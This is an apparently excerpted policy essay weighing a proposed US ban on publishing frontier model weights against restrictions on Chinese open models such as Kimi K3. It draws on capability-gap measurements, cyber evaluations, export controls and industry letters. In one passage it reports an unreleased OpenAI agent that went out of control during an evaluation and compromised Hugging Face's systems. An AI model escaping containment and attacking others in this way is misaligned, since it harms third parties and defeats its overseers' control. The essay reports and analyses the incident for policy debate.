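On 21 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against a ban. He was responding to Washington and the laboratories lobbying it, not to Khosla. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he argued that open models introduce more people to AI, many of whom will then pay for more convenient and reliable closed services. He saw "zero possibility" of China driving American companies out of business.

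Huang also called the fear of a Chinese back door a "misconception", because companies can download the models and set their own guardrails, according to *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He acknowledged that Nvidia would benefit, since more use of AI means selling "a lot more NVIDIA computers". Running a model on American machines keeps the data in the United States. But Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that a locally run Chinese model still repeats Communist Party positions, such as denying the Tiananmen Square massacre. If so, Huang has answered the worry about spying better than the worry about values, which is closer to Khosla's.

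Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz and 20 other companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July (original version in Nvidia, 2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI (Microsoft, 2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic that June is a fair illustration of this risk, because customers have no copy to fall back on when a developer has to switch off a closed model.

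The letter's signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, while accepting legal action against unlawful copying of closed models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) found the defense of distillation surprising. It is a strange position for OpenAI to endorse, since the company had accused Chinese competitors of siphoning capabilities from its models.

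Three days later, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other members, including Thinking Machines. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposes a ban, but he rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Forlini reports that he wrote on his blog that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Neither side has shown that its view holds for AI in general. Who benefits more probably depends on whether defenders can repair a flaw as fast as attackers can exploit it, and a hospital running old software often can't.

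A separate group of nearly 200 smaller companies, including the privacy company Proton and the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes their requests for "world-leading American open-weight models" and for continued access to those "already available worldwide". They wanted targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they said would not stop the models spreading. Suhail Doshi, the founder of one company in the group, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and that the survivors would have to pay Anthropic.

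The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source, makes a security argument against a ban in *Openness Made All of This Possible*. It warns that a ban would make it harder for Americans to examine Chinese models while leaving them available to everyone else.

### Two different bans

Khosla wants to stop Americans from publishing frontier weights, whereas the start-ups were trying to keep the government from taking Chinese weights away from Americans. The industry letter also arose from the dispute over Chinese weights, but its signatories never mention China, and their objection to prohibiting open weights is broad enough to cover Khosla's ban.

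A person can support restrictions on Chinese models and still oppose restrictions on American open-weight models. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, proposed in July 2026 to keep more Chinese models out of federal agencies and to bar government contractors from using them. He also wanted to "actively nurture an open AI ecosystem" in the United States, because he expected customers to prefer an American option. Khosla's rule would instead hold back American open models at the frontier.

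The effect of each ban would also depend on the other. If Washington adopted both, American start-ups would have to choose between closed models and American open ones from below the frontier, and many would face the higher bills that Doshi predicted. If it adopted only Khosla's, they could keep using Kimi K3, and would have more reason to because all American frontier models would be closed.

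## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Khosla and most of his American critics want the United States to lead in AI. They disagree about whether closed weights slow China down, whether influence comes from having the best model or the most widely used one, and whether frontier models are dangerous enough to restrict. The evidence is much better on the first question than on the second.

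### What China has gained from American weights

Khosla's side can point to ChatBIT, a military tool that Chinese researchers built from Meta's Llama. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six people worked on it, including some at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They took a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama and trained it further on 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce the ban.

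The military value of ChatBIT is unclear. Its makers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that they found it beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on two standard measures. Those measures score how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer, so they are weak evidence of its usefulness to an army. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 training records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words and word fragments used in ordinary training.

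Khosla's rule would not have stopped ChatBIT. It was built on a model with 13 billion parameters, which was well below the state of the art in 2023, and he would leave such models open. The weights may also not have come from an open release. Reuters calls the model Llama 2 but dates it to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama, and Cheung's account has the same inconsistency. Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked it within about a week.

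Advocates of openness point instead to what Chinese laboratories have built themselves. DeepSeek built R1 on its own earlier work and published it in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model with the reasoning hidden. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures R1 as 130 days behind the closed frontier.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, is harder to dismiss as a copy. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as ChatBIT, and it debuted at the top of a leaderboard for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and used to train open models at the research institute Ai2, credits Moonshot with good work on data, algorithms and architecture. One of K3's components resembles a design that researchers at MIT and Nvidia published in late 2024. If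 American openness helped Moonshot, published research may have mattered more than published weights. That would support Khosla's wish to hold back research but give little support to his proposed ban on releasing models.

### Closed models leak too

Some Americans suspect that Chinese laboratories owe their progress to distillation, which requires only a closed model's answers. The evidence on Moonshot's Kimi K3 is thin. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). Lambert thinks distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree".

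Anthropic takes the threat seriously enough to lose revenue over it. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the company reported industrial-scale attempts to extract its models' reasoning in October 2026. It banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its new defences had cut the reasoning an outsider could extract by 90 to 99 percent. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, that would suggest distillation had been important. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out too soon afterwards to show whether it had been.

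Chips also get past export controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had broken the controls by using Nvidia chips to develop K3, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly responded by late July. Lambert had also heard that Chinese laboratories were evading the controls to get useful amounts of computing power.

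Khosla could reply that some leakage does not justify publishing the weights. A company that distils a model still has to train its own, and usually gets a weaker one, whereas a company that downloads the weights has the model itself. But a ban on publishing weights can add less protection the more China can get through distillation and diverted chips.

### What a few months are worth

The gap between open and closed models sets a rough limit on how much a rival gains from publication. In July 2026 Lambert put the gap at perhaps three to five months. If an American laboratory publishes its best model's weights on launch day, a Chinese company that would have matched the model three to five months later saves that much time, plus the cost of training. If the laboratory sells access for two months before publishing the weights, the company saves only one to three months.

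Raschka's figures from December allow the same calculation with real dates. He takes the date an open model's weights became public and counts back to the date a publicly available closed model first scored as well on a single index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. If Anthropic had published Fable 5.1's weights at launch, Chinese companies would have had a model that good about nine weeks sooner.

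By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, simply because 29 more days had passed and no open model had overtaken it. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 was well ahead, scoring 368 to K3.1 Pro's 337.

Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability between January and May 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. In October 2026 it put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, according to its *Open-weight models*. dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the US frontier in April. All of these estimates compare only models that outsiders can test. American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private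 models, so the gap between laboratories could be greater.

The calculation also covers only one release. If American companies published every frontier model at launch, Chinese companies would never be behind in the models they could use, and could start each new project from the latest American one. Khosla worries more about that policy than about any single release, and a limit of a few months is too low for it.

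Three months is a little over 1% of the twenty-year contest Khosla once predicted, but about 6% of the time between December 2026 and the end of 2030. How much a month matters also depends on what the models can do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. A month's delay in 2026 therefore sets a rival back further than it did in early 2025.

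For some Chinese companies, though, chips are the tighter limit. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after K3's launch because it had run out of computing capacity, Scientific American reported. If an American open-weight model had been released that week, Moonshot could not have served it to enough customers either.

A more basic problem for the ban is that American laboratories were already keeping their best weights closed by choice. On 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model on Raschka's index was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier. It scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 177 days before, and was about three months behind K3.1 Pro, so a Chinese company looking for the strongest free model had a better one at home. A legal ban would therefore have denied China very little at that moment. It would matter if an American company decided to publish a model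 much closer to its best, which is also what advocates of American open models want.

### The best model or the most used one

Khosla expects the winner to spread its values by supplying the world with AI doctors and teachers. His critics can accept that and still ask whether the company with the best model is more likely to supply these services than one that gives a slightly worse model away.

Chinese models are cheaper. In a long simulated cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, each attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did not get as far. Many customers in poorer countries would accept somewhat lower quality to save that much.

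Use of Chinese models has grown, but the figures are patchy. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek trailed American developers in adoption but had contributed to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, attributed about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025 to Chinese developers and just under 16% to American ones. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because a hobbyist who tries a model once counts as much as a hosting company that downloads it once and serves a million people.

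The most quoted number is 80%, which people often misquote as the share of all American start-ups that use Chinese models. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz gave that number in 2025, when he was talking about start-ups that build on open-source models. If a quarter of start-ups do so, 80% of that quarter is a fifth of the total. The number was also one investor's impression of the companies he met, not a survey result.

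Revenue figures support the opposite conclusion. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, so many businesses still pay for closed models even though cheaper ones are available. Khosla can fairly say that the best model wins the most valuable customers. A supporter of openness can answer that those customers do not include, for example, a poor country's health ministry.

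None of these figures measures influence over anyone's values. A company can download K3, retrain it to remove Chinese political positions, and never deal with Moonshot again. A closed supplier has more power over its customers because it can cut them off, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. That gives Washington the leverage Khosla wants, but it also gives a hospital in Nairobi a good reason to choose a Chinese model that it can run on its own machines.

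Lambert, who favours open models, accepts part of Khosla's case. He wants American companies to keep making the best models because that lets the United States shape the technology and its values. He also agrees with Dean Ball of OpenAI that strong open models cut the profits of closed laboratories and leave them less money to invest in the next model. That should seriously concern Khosla. However, free Chinese models also cut American laboratories' profits, and an American ban would not remove them.

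### Whether frontier models are dangerous enough to restrict

The US government has already treated two closed models as too sensitive for foreigners. Khawam recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Both were available again on 1 July.

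That order was much stricter than Khosla's rule, under which foreigners could still license the best American models. It is evidence of what officials feared, but not of how dangerous the models were. It also looked odd within weeks, because K3, which had beaten Fable 5 in front-end coding, was due to be available for anyone in the world to download by the end of July.

K3 did much worse in cyber tests. American and British government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected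 company.

These results support keeping some frontier weights closed, for a reason Khosla seldom gives. AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can use the same capabilities without safeguards. That lag, four to seven months, may be trivial in an economic contest but still long enough to repair a lot of software. The argument would apply to a dangerous model from any country, whether or not China gained anything.

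Lambert doubts that the danger has arrived. He thinks the harm would have been relatively minor if Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Mythos, though he admits that few public tests are available to judge this. He still calls it "an incredibly safe equilibrium" for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear, and he wants that delay because capabilities are hard to measure in advance. This puts him closer to Khosla on timing than their camps suggest. But he opposes heavy regulation of open models because he thinks it would only postpone their arrival and encourage people to stop preparing.

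The advocates' best example of open models helping defenders comes from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI agent went out of control during an evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model, in its response. According to The Decoder, the company fended off the attack, but doing so took real effort.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI called this overstated and said attackers adapt faster than defenders, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. One successful defence cannot settle the disagreement, particularly since a closed model might have worked just as well.

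The incident is also weak evidence against Khosla's ban. GLM 5.2 was about four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, so Hugging Face did not need frontier weights to defend itself. Because GLM 5.2 is Chinese, a ban on American publishers would have left it available. The incident is much stronger evidence against a ban on Chinese models. The attacker was a closed American model, so the incident also shows that keeping a model's weights private does not keep the model contained.

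### Khosla and Washington after Kimi K3

Khosla's agreement with David Sacks after K3's release seems to conflict with his own proposals. According to TNW, Sacks complained about blocked data centres, state regulations and a push for federal agencies to approve frontier models before release. Khosla had suggested such vetting in December 2024, and his proposed ban would also require officials to decide which models companies may release. He may have meant to endorse only the broader complaint about over-regulation. He also said that immigration policy drives away talent, which is consistent with his earlier call for a bill to bring in educated technology workers.

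Neither Khosla's remarks about K3 nor his argument for closing American weights shows whether he supports restricting Chinese models. He wants to keep technology from China, and taking K3 away from American companies would not do that. But he also fears Chinese influence over Western voters, which might lead him to support restrictions.

Trump's advisers disagreed. *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Sacks blamed American companies' guardrails, while Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, praised a call to "let the free market work". The White House had already held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to avoid friction with Beijing. A panel of government agencies had approved the additions by June, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese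 firms* (Stan, 2026).

By mid-October the US government had not listed the Chinese open-weight companies or banned their models from the commercial market, according to Zhou. Congress was considering narrower measures. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A provision in the Senate's draft defence bill would keep the Pentagon from using models by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others, or any model substantially derived from them. An American company that retrained K3 and renamed it could therefore lose the Pentagon as a customer.

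The administration has moved further on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, because Chinese companies had been renting them in other countries' data centres. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China must now identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

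Khosla has long wanted strong export controls, and this rule adds more. It also addresses the shortage that stopped Moonshot from selling subscriptions. Washington has left American developers free to publish weights. Reflection AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, released its first open-weight model in October, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.
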